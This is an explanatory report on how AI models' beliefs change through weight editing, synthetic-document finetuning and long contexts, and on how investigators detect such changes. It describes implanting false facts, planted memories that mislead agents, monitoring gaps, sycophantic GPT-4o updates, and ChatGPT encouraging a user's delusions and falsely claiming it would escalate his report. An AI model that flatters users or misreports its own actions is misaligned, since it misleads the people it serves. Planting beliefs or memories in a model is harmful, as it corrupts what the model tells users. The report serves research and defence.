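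Such a test might also need about 800 answers at each measurement, for example 100 questions asked eight times each, to distinguish a shift of five percentage points from chance. The last few measurements should come long after the session has moved on to other work, because that is when levelling off and recovery would start to look different.

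## How each kind of change can be detected

An edit or a training run leaves a lasting difference in a model's weights, which anyone with an earlier copy can find by comparing the weights. Drift leaves the weights unchanged, so someone has to question the affected instance while its context still exists to detect it.

Users can run a rough first test by asking the same question in a new conversation with memory switched off. Suppose a chatbot recommends baking a cake at 450°F. If it recommends 350°F in the new conversation, the context probably caused the first answer. If it keeps recommending 450°F in new conversations, the weights or the developer's system prompt are more likely the cause. The test can mislead, because single answers vary by chance and a trained-in belief may affect some tasks but not others.

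### Comparing a model with an earlier copy

The simplest comparison uses a checksum, a short number computed from all the weights in a file. If even one weight has changed, the checksum will almost certainly differ. Checksums don't show what changed, though, and harmless operations such as rounding the weights to save memory also alter them.

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones reveals more about the change. For a ROME edit, the difference is Λ(*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ, confined to a single matrix. Every row of it is a multiple of the same vector, which is unusual, and Λ points from the old value towards the new one. Finetuning is harder to interpret this way because it usually makes small changes to many matrices.

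*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore compares activations instead. The researchers ran the original and finetuned versions of a model on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the finetuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two versions' middle-layer activations across the texts. They used two techniques to interpret these averages. Patchscope translates a vector into the words it makes more likely. The other technique adds a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's activations, which makes the model write text similar to its finetuning documents.

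One model was a copy of Gemma 3 1B trained on false documents about baking cakes. Patchscope's top words for it included "Culinary" and "masterful". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model started writing about a cake-baking method.

The researchers gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 finetuned models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts through SDF. A second model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad purpose of the training.

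| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

To get a grade of 2 on the false facts, the agent only had to name the topic. An agent that concludes "this model has learned about baking" has not yet found the 450°F claim, but it can focus its next questions on baking.

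An exact earlier copy of the model may not be necessary. On five false facts in two small models, the agent did about as well when it compared the finetuned chat model with the version from before any chat training. Developers of open models often publish that version.

The method fails when the training data is more varied. Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades were 2 or lower. The researchers tested this only on models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, but Slocum and colleagues also used equal numbers to stop their models from bringing up the false fact everywhere. A developer who does the same to avoid side effects may therefore hide the evidence too. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. A clear trace is good evidence of narrow training, but its absence doesn't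 rule out an implanted belief.

### Finding a direct edit without the original

Someone who downloads a modified model from a public website may not know which original it came from. Direct edits can often still be detected because they make the new answer unnaturally probable. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared the probability of the original answers in unedited models with that of the new answers after editing. In GPT-2 XL, the average was 0.045 for the original answers and 0.87 for the new answers after editing with ROME. The difference was much smaller in the newer Llama 3.2 3B, where the averages were about 0.00002 and 0.0002.

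*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) uses this kind of signal to classify facts as edited or unedited. For each fact, a simple classifier receives the model's last-layer activations and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. It was trained on only 126 examples, half of them edited. Its accuracy, measured by F1 score, depended on the editing method. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that were flagged. Scores ranged from 98.0% for ROME edits to the 6-billion-weight GPT-J down to 53.6% for edits to GPT-2 XL with MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. Classifiers trained on the same facts before any editing scored 46 to 51%, so the MEND result was barely better than guessing.

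The classifier still worked on versions of the two models that were later finetuned to follow instructions. It sometimes failed when the edited facts came from a different dataset. For MALMEN, another method that trains a second network, the score fell as low as 6.8%, meaning the classifier missed nearly all the edited facts. In practice, the investigator also needs a list of facts to check, and the study assumed that they know which editing method to look for.

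Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed the need for a list by working from the edited matrix alone. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by strength:

*M* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each σ is the strength of a part, and each *u* and *v* is a vector of length 1. An edit has to be strong enough to override the old answer, so much of it should be in the few strongest parts. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest part pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several parts.

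To reverse an edit, the researchers deleted up to 15 of the strongest parts. They counted a reversal as successful if the model predicted the same next token as the original model. In a separate experiment, they trained a copy of the model to name the new answer when given only the edited matrix. The table gives their results for ROME.

| Model | Named the new answer | Original answer restored, best setting | New answer still given |
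|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Deleting the strongest parts removed edits more reliably than it restored the old answers. For example, one edit changed Llama 3's answer for the musician Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium. After the deletion, the model's answer was the United States. In Qwen2.5, the deletion failed to remove an edit that attributed a BMW to Nissan.

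The first column is not fully independent of the original model. An investigator can run the check without the original, but building the tool required it, because the training set consisted of 600 matrices, each made by applying a single edit to the same original.

Deleting parts of a matrix can also help show whether it contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues had models continue 100 unrelated texts with between 0 and 15 parts removed, and counted how many different continuations each text received. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 and 1.36. An investigator can use this test without suspecting a particular fact, but would have to choose a threshold and find out how often it gives false alarms.

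### Is the old fact still there?

These edits can be reversed so often that they seem to hide a fact without erasing it. Holmov and colleagues tested this by training a single mask that sets some of the edited weights to zero, then applying it to many different edits. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer, and made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the edits that weren't used to train it. They propose that an edit adds an exaggerated signal that draws the attention of later layers away from the original fact. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%.

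Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered models' pre-edit answers without changing the weights. They used 1,000 known edits to train a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before the question, to bring out the old answers, then tested it on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the model's top answer matched its pre-edit answer 80.07% of the time. With a prefix of ordinary text, which anyone could paste into a chat window, the match rate was 49.0%.

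An investigator could look for edits by asking each question with and without such a prefix, but a different answer would not prove an edit, because a prefix can also change an unedited model's answers. When Baser and colleagues tried their method on unedited models, it improved the recall of facts by 53.9% relative to ordinary questioning. Training the 16-vector version also required the original model's predictions, so this method too depends on an earlier copy at some stage.

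*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that edits to the weights are difficult to reverse without the original model. Its analysis of reversibility is preliminary, and the results above contradict this finding for ROME and similar methods. Those results are limited evidence about larger models, since the largest model in any of these studies had 8 billion weights.

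### Beliefs implanted by finetuning

A belief implanted with synthetic documents is harder to find without the original model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves finetuning to future work, and the mask and the matrix method both rely on the exaggerated signal that a direct edit produces. There is no obvious reason why a fact learned from 40,000 varied documents would produce the same signal. Investigators can therefore best detect direct edits, the shallow changes that failed to carry over to related tasks in Slocum and colleagues' study.

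Internal signs of doubt are also little help, because the SDF models that Sutradhar and Roger tested showed almost none about their implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe did better with the less plausible claims, but an investigator would need to know which claims to test and have examples of facts implanted in the same model to fit the probe.

The remaining option is to question the model and look mainly for inconsistency. If someone has edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the investigator can ask which airport is nearest to it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) tests the model more directly by making it choose between the original answer, the new one and "uncertain". This can expose an edit that looks successful when the model answers freely. SDF beliefs are more consistent, but a model may still express them only in some tasks, as with the inverse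 cube law, so the investigator should also vary the type of task.

Questioning works much better when the investigator already has a suspicion to follow up, as the 39% success rate of the agent with 50 questions suggests. Side effects can raise such a suspicion. For example, a model that has become unusually willing to call invented places real may have gone through SDF, although the investigator would need the model's earlier score for comparison.

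Standard checks miss other side effects. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B using LoRA. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed the same to four decimal places. But on facts that Anand had not edited, the model became worse at deciding whether to trust its memory or a document that contradicted it. In the quarter of these decisions where it was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, the edited model scored no better than chance on MMLU but still passed the usual editing checks, which test whether the model learned the new fact and whether its unrelated answers stayed the same.

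### Copying a session and questioning the copy

Because a session consists of text, researchers can question a copy of it, as Ding and colleagues did with their coding sessions. A full procedure for measuring changes of belief in this way would have six steps:

1. Choose the questions before the session starts, so that nobody can pick the ones that happened to change.
2. Ask each question several times in fresh contexts, to find out how much the answers vary when nothing has happened.
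3. At set points in the session, copy the whole context, including the system prompt, retrieved memories and tool results.
4. Ask one question in each copy and then discard it, so that one question can't affect the answer to another.
5. In other copies, set small tasks that depend on the same beliefs. For the oven temperature, this could be writing a recipe for a home cook.
6. Do the same with a control session of equal length that has nothing to do with the questions.

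A user who can see only the conversation can't do step 3 properly, because the context also includes the system prompt and any memory notes. An application's developer can usually do it.

If a model gets a difficult question right before a session and wrong afterwards, it may have changed its view or made a reasoning mistake. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. The model's skill then doesn't affect which option it prefers, so a change of preference after the context grows is easier to interpret. The study found that size alone did not make models more consistent.

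### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions in fresh contexts and record its answers. They ask the questions again in fresh contexts, and 12 answers differ from the first set. They then ask the same questions in copies of a long session, and 38 answers differ from the first set. The session seems to account for 26 changes, or 13 percentage points.

The uncertainty depends on how they analyse the results. If they treat 6% and 19% as coming from two unrelated sets of questions, the 95% margin is

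1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.19 × 0.81 / 200) ≈ 0.064

so the estimate is 13 points, plus or minus about 6. Drift of some kind is very likely, but its true size could be anything from 7 to 19 points.

But these are the same 200 questions, and some of them are simply unstable. A model that says yes nine times out of ten may happen to say no the first time. It will then probably say yes both on re-asking and after the session, and the question will count as changed in both comparisons. A paired analysis looks at each question separately. Suppose the results are as follows:

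| | Same after the session | Changed after the session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same on re-asking | 158 | 30 | 188 |
| Changed on re-asking | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The eight questions that changed both times say nothing about the session, and neither do the 158 that never changed. The comparison rests on the 30 questions that changed only after the session and the four that changed only on re-asking. With *b* = 30, *c* = 4 and *n* = 200, the margin is

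1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* ≈ 0.054

Pairing leaves the estimate at 13 points but reduces the margin from 6.4 points to 5.4. It helps more when the answers are less stable. If 60 answers had changed on re-asking and 86 after the session, including 50 that changed both times, the difference would still be 13 points, but the margin would be 9.3 points without pairing and 6.4 with it.

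A paired analysis also identifies which answers changed, so the researchers can check whether the questions concerned the subject of the session and whether the answers moved towards what the model had read.

Repeating each question would improve the estimate further, because a single unusual answer would affect it less. If a model answers yes in nine out of ten fresh contexts but in four out of ten copies of the session, its rate of yes answers to that question has fallen by 50 percentage points.

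Neither margin covers differences between sessions, because all the copies share one history and another session on the same task might have gone differently. To estimate how much a model drifts in general, the researchers would have to run many sessions and compare the results. The questions may also be related, and 20 questions about gun control contain less information than 20 on separate subjects.

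### Commitments that the model never states

Copies can also show whether a model keeps to something it has never written down. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. A model receives ten numbers or ten things, such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and secretly chooses one. A second model asks yes-or-no questions to find out which. After every turn, the researchers copy the dialogue and, in the copy, ask the first model what it chose. They call this method branch-based probing and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

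The drift rate is the number of times the reported choice changes, divided by the number of turns. The table lists this rate for the models without extended reasoning.

| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Nearly every game included at least one change. Letting the models reason at length made the choice less stable in some cases and more stable in others. Random sampling is unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for these models.

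The model's answers often did not reveal the changes. GPT-4o's reported choice changed in 43% of turns in the number game, but its answers apparently never contradicted each other. The absence of contradictions depends on interpreting the contradiction measure as Luo and colleagues' discussion implies, because the printed definition is the reverse.

It isn't clear that any of this is drift, because the model may never have chosen anything. The dialogue contains no record of a choice, so when a copy has to name one, the model may pick something that fits the answers so far. The choice stopped shifting when the researchers put it in the context, as we would expect on either explanation. Activations could in principle carry a secret choice from turn to turn, and a probe that found one would help settle the question.

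In practice, the difference may not matter much. If a coding agent hasn't written down its theory of a bug, asking a copy of the session at each step may produce a different theory every time, and anyone who asks only once would mistake that answer for a settled view.

### Tracing a change to one memory

The cause of drift in a session can be hard to find, because the agent may have retrieved several stored notes before it acted, and the one responsible may not look suspicious. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, estimate how much each retrieved memory contributes to a harmful change. They use "memory drift" to mean an agent going wrong because of a misleading or planted memory, which is narrower than incidental drift.

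The basic method is an experiment on copies. The researchers restore an agent to its state just before an action and let it continue twice. One copy has all its memories. In the other, a language model has rewritten one memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. Everything else is the same, including the random seed. They then record whether rewriting the memory

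- changed the agent's next action, such as the tool it used or the details it entered,
- stopped an attack that had otherwise succeeded,
- stopped a breach of the rules, or
- let the agent complete a task that it had otherwise failed.

They do this three times for each memory and take the majority result.

Running the experiment for every memory during real work would take too long, so Pan and colleagues use the recorded results to train a 7-billion-parameter model. It predicts the four outcomes from the task, the history, the memory in question and the other memories, all of which are available before the agent acts. The highest of the four predictions is the memory's risk score. If the score reaches a set threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent sees it. This added 1.52 seconds per task on average, whereas running the experiments directly took roughly 20 times as long.

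The researchers tested the scores on three benchmarks with three different agents. A randomly chosen harmful memory scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one in 77 to 94% of cases. Harmful memories are rare, however, so the scores are less useful than they sound. On the hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of memories were harmful. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, the system caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would catch about 23 of 41 harmful ones and also flag 96 harmless ones, so only about a fifth of its warnings would be correct.

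False alarms do less damage because the system rewrites what it flags instead of deleting it. In tests, the full defence cut the success rate of attacks from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agents completed more of their ordinary tasks. With a threshold close to zero, however, the system rewrote nearly everything and the agents' performance collapsed.

The same memory can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another, and a filter that judges each memory by its wording alone would miss the difference. On one benchmark, a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.47 when the researchers withheld the agent's history from the scoring model, and to 0.39 when they scrambled it instead.

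All these tests used memories planted to mislead the agent, so they don't show how well the system would find a note that went wrong by accident. The measurement depends on the judgment of the model that rewrites memories about what to remove. In the bakery example, the note "bake cakes at 450°F" is correct for the bakery but wrong for a home cook. It contains no harmful instruction, so the model might leave it unchanged.

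Pan and colleagues also change only one memory at a time. If two notes give 450°F, rewriting only one leaves the recipe unchanged, so neither seems to have any influence. Summaries and memory files often repeat the same claim, so this could be a serious gap in detecting incidental drift. Rewriting related notes together would help, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of notes.

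### Where these measurements can mislead

Reading a model's activations does not necessarily avoid the problems of questioning it, because a probe that works in short contexts can fail in long ones. In two conversations, the factuality probe of Lampinen and colleagues gave reversed readings on the topics discussed but still classified general facts correctly. A monitor built on such a probe could indicate a change of belief when the model had only taken on a role. Researchers would have to check the probe on long conversations of the kind they want to monitor, not just on isolated questions.

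The question itself can also change the model's answer. Asking a copy of the session keeps the question out of the original, but the question can still influence the copy. After hours of work on a bakery's manuals, a model may take "How hot should the oven be for a cake?" to mean the bakery's ovens. Adding "in an ordinary home kitchen" removes the ambiguity but may also remind the model of a distinction it would otherwise have overlooked. Using several wordings and some tasks that never mention the subject would show how much the result depends on the question.

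To detect drift, it is better to ask a model about the subject itself and compare the answers than to ask whether its views have changed. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models notice tampering with their own output, takes a similar approach. It warns that models tend to say yes when asked if they have detected something, so it looks at how they react without being asked.

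Even a precise measurement doesn't separate drift from justified updating. The worked example would show the same 13-point change whether the model had absorbed an author's politics or read a report that corrected 26 mistaken beliefs. One way to tell them apart is to give fresh instances only the relevant evidence from the session, much as Xu and colleagues did in their artificial worlds. If the evidence alone accounted for 18 of the 26 net changes, the remaining eight would amount to four points, which is too few to distinguish from chance with 200 questions asked once each. Someone would still have to decide what counts as relevant evidence, which is often what people disagree about in moral and political questions.

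## Why incidental drift matters in deployed systems

Researchers can measure drift in copied sessions, but hardly anyone measures it in everyday chatbot conversations. Developers mostly test a model in fresh contexts before they release it. Regular users then ask it questions when its context already contains weeks of conversation or a page of stored notes. If that context changes what the model takes to be true or right, the tests don't show how it usually answers these users.

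### What developers know about long use

Developers noticed early that long conversations can change how chatbots behave. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a February 2023 post about the Bing chatbot's first week, reported that the model could become repetitive or stray from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft then limited people to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. The company said the vast majority of people found their answers within five exchanges, so the limit probably affected them little. A coding agent that takes thousands of steps couldn't work under such a limit.

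OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training may "degrade". For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so "degrade" must mean that the training influences the replies less.

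OpenAI has since reported progress, but with too little detail to judge it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These seem to be relative gains, and the announcement doesn't include the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% would count as a 50% improvement, as would one from 60% to 90%.

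System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, now include tests that last several turns. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used automated attackers that adjust their strategy from turn to turn, and conversations in which harmful intent becomes clear only from the whole exchange. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests over several turns about as well as its predecessor, and adds a multi-turn test on election integrity. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on an earlier card, gives that model's rate of harmless responses on self-harm as 99.7% for single messages but only 82% for conversations, which tended to be short. The gap doesn't measure drift, because the conversations may have been harder cases, but it does show that a nearly perfect score on single messages is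 weak evidence of how a model will do in conversations.

None of these tests measures whether a model's factual or moral beliefs shift during ordinary use, and it isn't clear that any developer publishes a test that does.

Longer tests may also need to use the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some in the ordinary chat interface and some through the API, the programming connection that automated tests rely on. The models behaved very differently in the two settings. Conversations with almost the same overall level of a behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, also developed very differently from turn to turn, so a single score can hide whether the behaviour was growing.

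### How two weeks of conversation change a model's advice

The best evidence that ordinary use changes a model's judgments comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student's questions and answers were kept in one continuous context, which grew to 34,416 tokens on average. The researchers then gave these contexts to several models along with new questions, and compared the answers with those from fresh contexts.

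They measured two kinds of sycophancy:

- **Agreement sycophancy** means overly agreeable or flattering answers. The researchers adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all ten authors had. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done anything wrong.
- **Perspective sycophancy** means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely. The models described a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, and the students rated from 1 to 4 how similar each description was to their own views.

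A model's answer to "Was I wrong?" implies what the model treats as right. If its verdict in a context that already contains earlier text differs from its verdict in a fresh one, that is a belief shift under Geng and colleagues' definition.

For agreement sycophancy, the researchers also tested memory profiles, which are short descriptions of a user that a model writes from past conversations. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers in fresh contexts, then the change in percentage points with each kind of user context.

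| Model | Fresh context | With the user's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |

With a profile, Gemini would fail to criticise the user in about 75% of cases instead of 30%. The changes are estimates for users who are neither men nor liberals, because the statistical model treats gender and politics separately, but neither gender nor politics made a significant difference.

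Unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length also increased agreement, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For GPT-4.1 Mini, this effect was as large as that of the students' own conversations. Shomik Jain, the study's lead author, told MIT News that length may sometimes matter more than content (*Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*).

The effect of the profiles is also hard to interpret, because each one came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions influence a model more than the information about the user does. If so, a developer could keep the memory and reduce the flattery by rewriting one sentence of the prompt. Commercial memory systems may work differently, and the researchers could not test them directly.

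The numbers depend on GPT-4o's judgments of which answers were sycophantic, which agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. For Llama, the researchers excluded 38% of the users' contexts because the model responded to them with nonsense, so its 25-point increase applies only to the remaining contexts.

The study measured perspective sycophancy only in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Having a student's conversations in the context made no significant difference by itself, but it mattered when the conversations revealed the student's politics. When a model inferred a student's views very accurately, its explanations scored closer to those views than when it could not infer them at all, by 0.40 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Students gave different ratings to the explanations with and without context 48% of the time. However, they never compared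 two explanations generated without context, so some of that 48% may be ordinary variation.

Two people who ask the same model the same question can get different answers because of what each has discussed with it before. Neither can easily find this out, since each sees only one of the answers.

### How stored facts change a model's reasoning

Memory can affect a model's reasons even when the final answer still looks sensible. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed a short statement about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability, before open-ended questions where it should make no difference. Three annotators had unanimously approved the 422 questions in the main set. Another model then assigned each step of the written reasoning to one of 11 value categories, grouped as social, practical, protective and personal.

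To compare the reasoning with and without the statement, the researchers lined up the two sequences of categories in order and counted mismatches:

drift = (mismatches in the best alignment) / (number of steps in the longer sequence)

Suppose a model reasons about a dispute at work in protective, practical and social steps, but in protective, personal and social steps when the user's age is in memory. The best alignment of the two sequences has one mismatch in three steps, so the drift is 0.33. Repeating a step does not increase the drift, because several steps in one sequence can line up with a single step in the other.

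In one control on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Qwen3-4B, meaningless additions, such as filler words or extra punctuation, didn't significantly increase drift. The other control added statements about major life events that should affect advice, such as a bereavement, and these raised drift by 77.8% in Claude and 23.2% in Qwen.

The statements about users had clear effects in all four models tested. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. These effect sizes come from a second drift measure, which also compares how often each category appears.

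| Model | Effect size across ten user attributes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 to 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35 to 0.49 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.35 means that reasoning with the statement drifts more than reasoning without it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For an effect size of 0.98, the figure is about 76%. Being transgender and having a disability were usually among the three attributes with the largest effects, so the drift may be a problem of fairness as well as accuracy.

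Some of this drift may be harmless, since a model that adds a sympathetic sentence about the user's disability could score higher even if it gives the same advice. But Fang and colleagues report that human raters also found the affected answers less helpful and more distracted. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and asked one question at a time, so their results show that a stored fact can influence reasoning, but they don't show that the influence grows with use.

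### Acting on a changed belief, and saving it

A user can ignore bad advice, but an agent may act on a changed belief before anyone notices the change. If an agent controls a home oven and uses the 450°F it read in the bakery's manuals, it burns the cake. Grok 4's decisions after reading conservative books are the strongest sign that drift can affect actions, although those decisions were simulated.

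Agents are also running for longer. In September 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such an agent has no obvious moment for a fresh start. OpenAI says it checks all of Astra's work with tools for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power. This monitoring might stop an agent from deleting someone's files, but it would probably miss one that has picked up the wrong oven temperature, because that agent would seem to be doing its job.

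Saving the belief to memory lets it outlast the session. The user may not know that anything has been saved. Fang and colleagues point out that audits have found systems storing memories without any explicit action by the user.

We don't know how often memory makes a deployed chatbot worse. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. Jain and colleagues' study found large effects, but it came later and used a different memory system, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement.

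### A change that OpenAI could withdraw

Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended, but a developer can withdraw the result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

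The tests before release missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. Without one, longer test conversations might not have helped.

The correction was quick:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
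|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI could do this because all the affected users were using the same new weights and the company still had the old ones. The shared weights probably also helped people notice the problem, since the flattery appeared in many conversations at once and users could compare examples.

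OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance, and it admits that the release notes contained too little information. Even so, the change had a date and a version. For a later update to GPT-5, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the new version's test results with those of the 15 August version. OpenAI still changes whole versions. In October 2026, it adjusted GPT-6 for users of its Free and Go plans to reduce flattering language, as Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* reports.

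*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses over a million words that Allan Brooks exchanged with ChatGPT. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. When he finally asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely said that it would escalate the matter internally. When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcript, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

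Brooks's experience dates from May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, so restoring the earlier version didn't prevent conversations like his. This single extreme case can't show how much of ChatGPT's behaviour came from the accumulated conversation and how much from a tendency already in the weights. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that the two can combine, because several models in their study started out fairly sycophantic and became more so with added context.

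### Reach, record and reversibility

A bad change to the weights may still do more harm than drift, because it reaches every user at once, while drift within one conversation usually affects one person.

| | Change by training or editing | Drift within a session | Drift saved to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it reaches | Everyone who uses the version | Usually one user | One user, or everyone who shares the memory, in later sessions |
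| What record it leaves | A version and a date, sometimes with notes and test results | The transcript | A note, often without the reason for it |
| How to reverse it | Restore the earlier version | Start a new session | Find the note and correct or delete it |
| What reversal costs | The update's improvements | The useful part of the context | Anything useful in the note |

How long a fault lasts matters as well as how many people it reaches. Suppose a faulty version of a model gives a wrong answer to everyone who asks a certain question, and the developer withdraws it after four days. Drift that causes the same wrong answer in 1% of those conversations would take 400 days to mislead as many people. It might well last that long if each user sees only one odd answer and nobody connects these answers. The GPT-4o update was easy to spot because flattery shows in almost any conversation, but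 a false belief about a single drug could go unnoticed for a long time even if it were trained into every copy of a model.

Users have more control over drift than over training, since they can open a new conversation whenever they like but can't restore an earlier version of ChatGPT. However, it's hard for them to know when they need a new conversation. Brooks could have started one at any point in the month, but he first had to suspect that something was wrong with the current one.

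Context also often changes a model's behavior in ways users want. Someone with a nut allergy wants a chatbot to remember it, and a programmer doesn't want to explain a project again every morning. GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase in sycophancy when given memory profiles, so a model can apparently use this kind of information without becoming more sycophantic.

Context can make a model safer too. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now gives ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier conversations so that it can recognise a danger that a single conversation wouldn't reveal. The company reports that GPT-5.5 Instant performed 39% better with them in cases of suicide and self-harm that extend over several conversations, and 52% better in cases of harm to others.

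### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy for a single important question is to ask it in a new session with memory switched off. This removes any drift from the user's earlier conversations, but it also removes the information stored about the user. That loss matters little for a question about cake temperatures, but it could make medical advice worse for someone with a long history of illness.

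A less drastic option is to keep the memory but use less of it. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots should show which stored details influenced an answer and let users choose how much personalisation they want. This reduces usefulness only slightly, but it only helps people who look at those details. Software could instead select relevant memories automatically, but it might leave out something important, such as an allergy. The false alarms in Pan and colleagues' tests suggest that it is hard to predict which memories will do harm.

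Notes could also expire, which would limit how long an error lasts. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In its tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. Expiry would be a bigger drawback for ordinary memory, because people expect a chatbot to remember their allergies next year.

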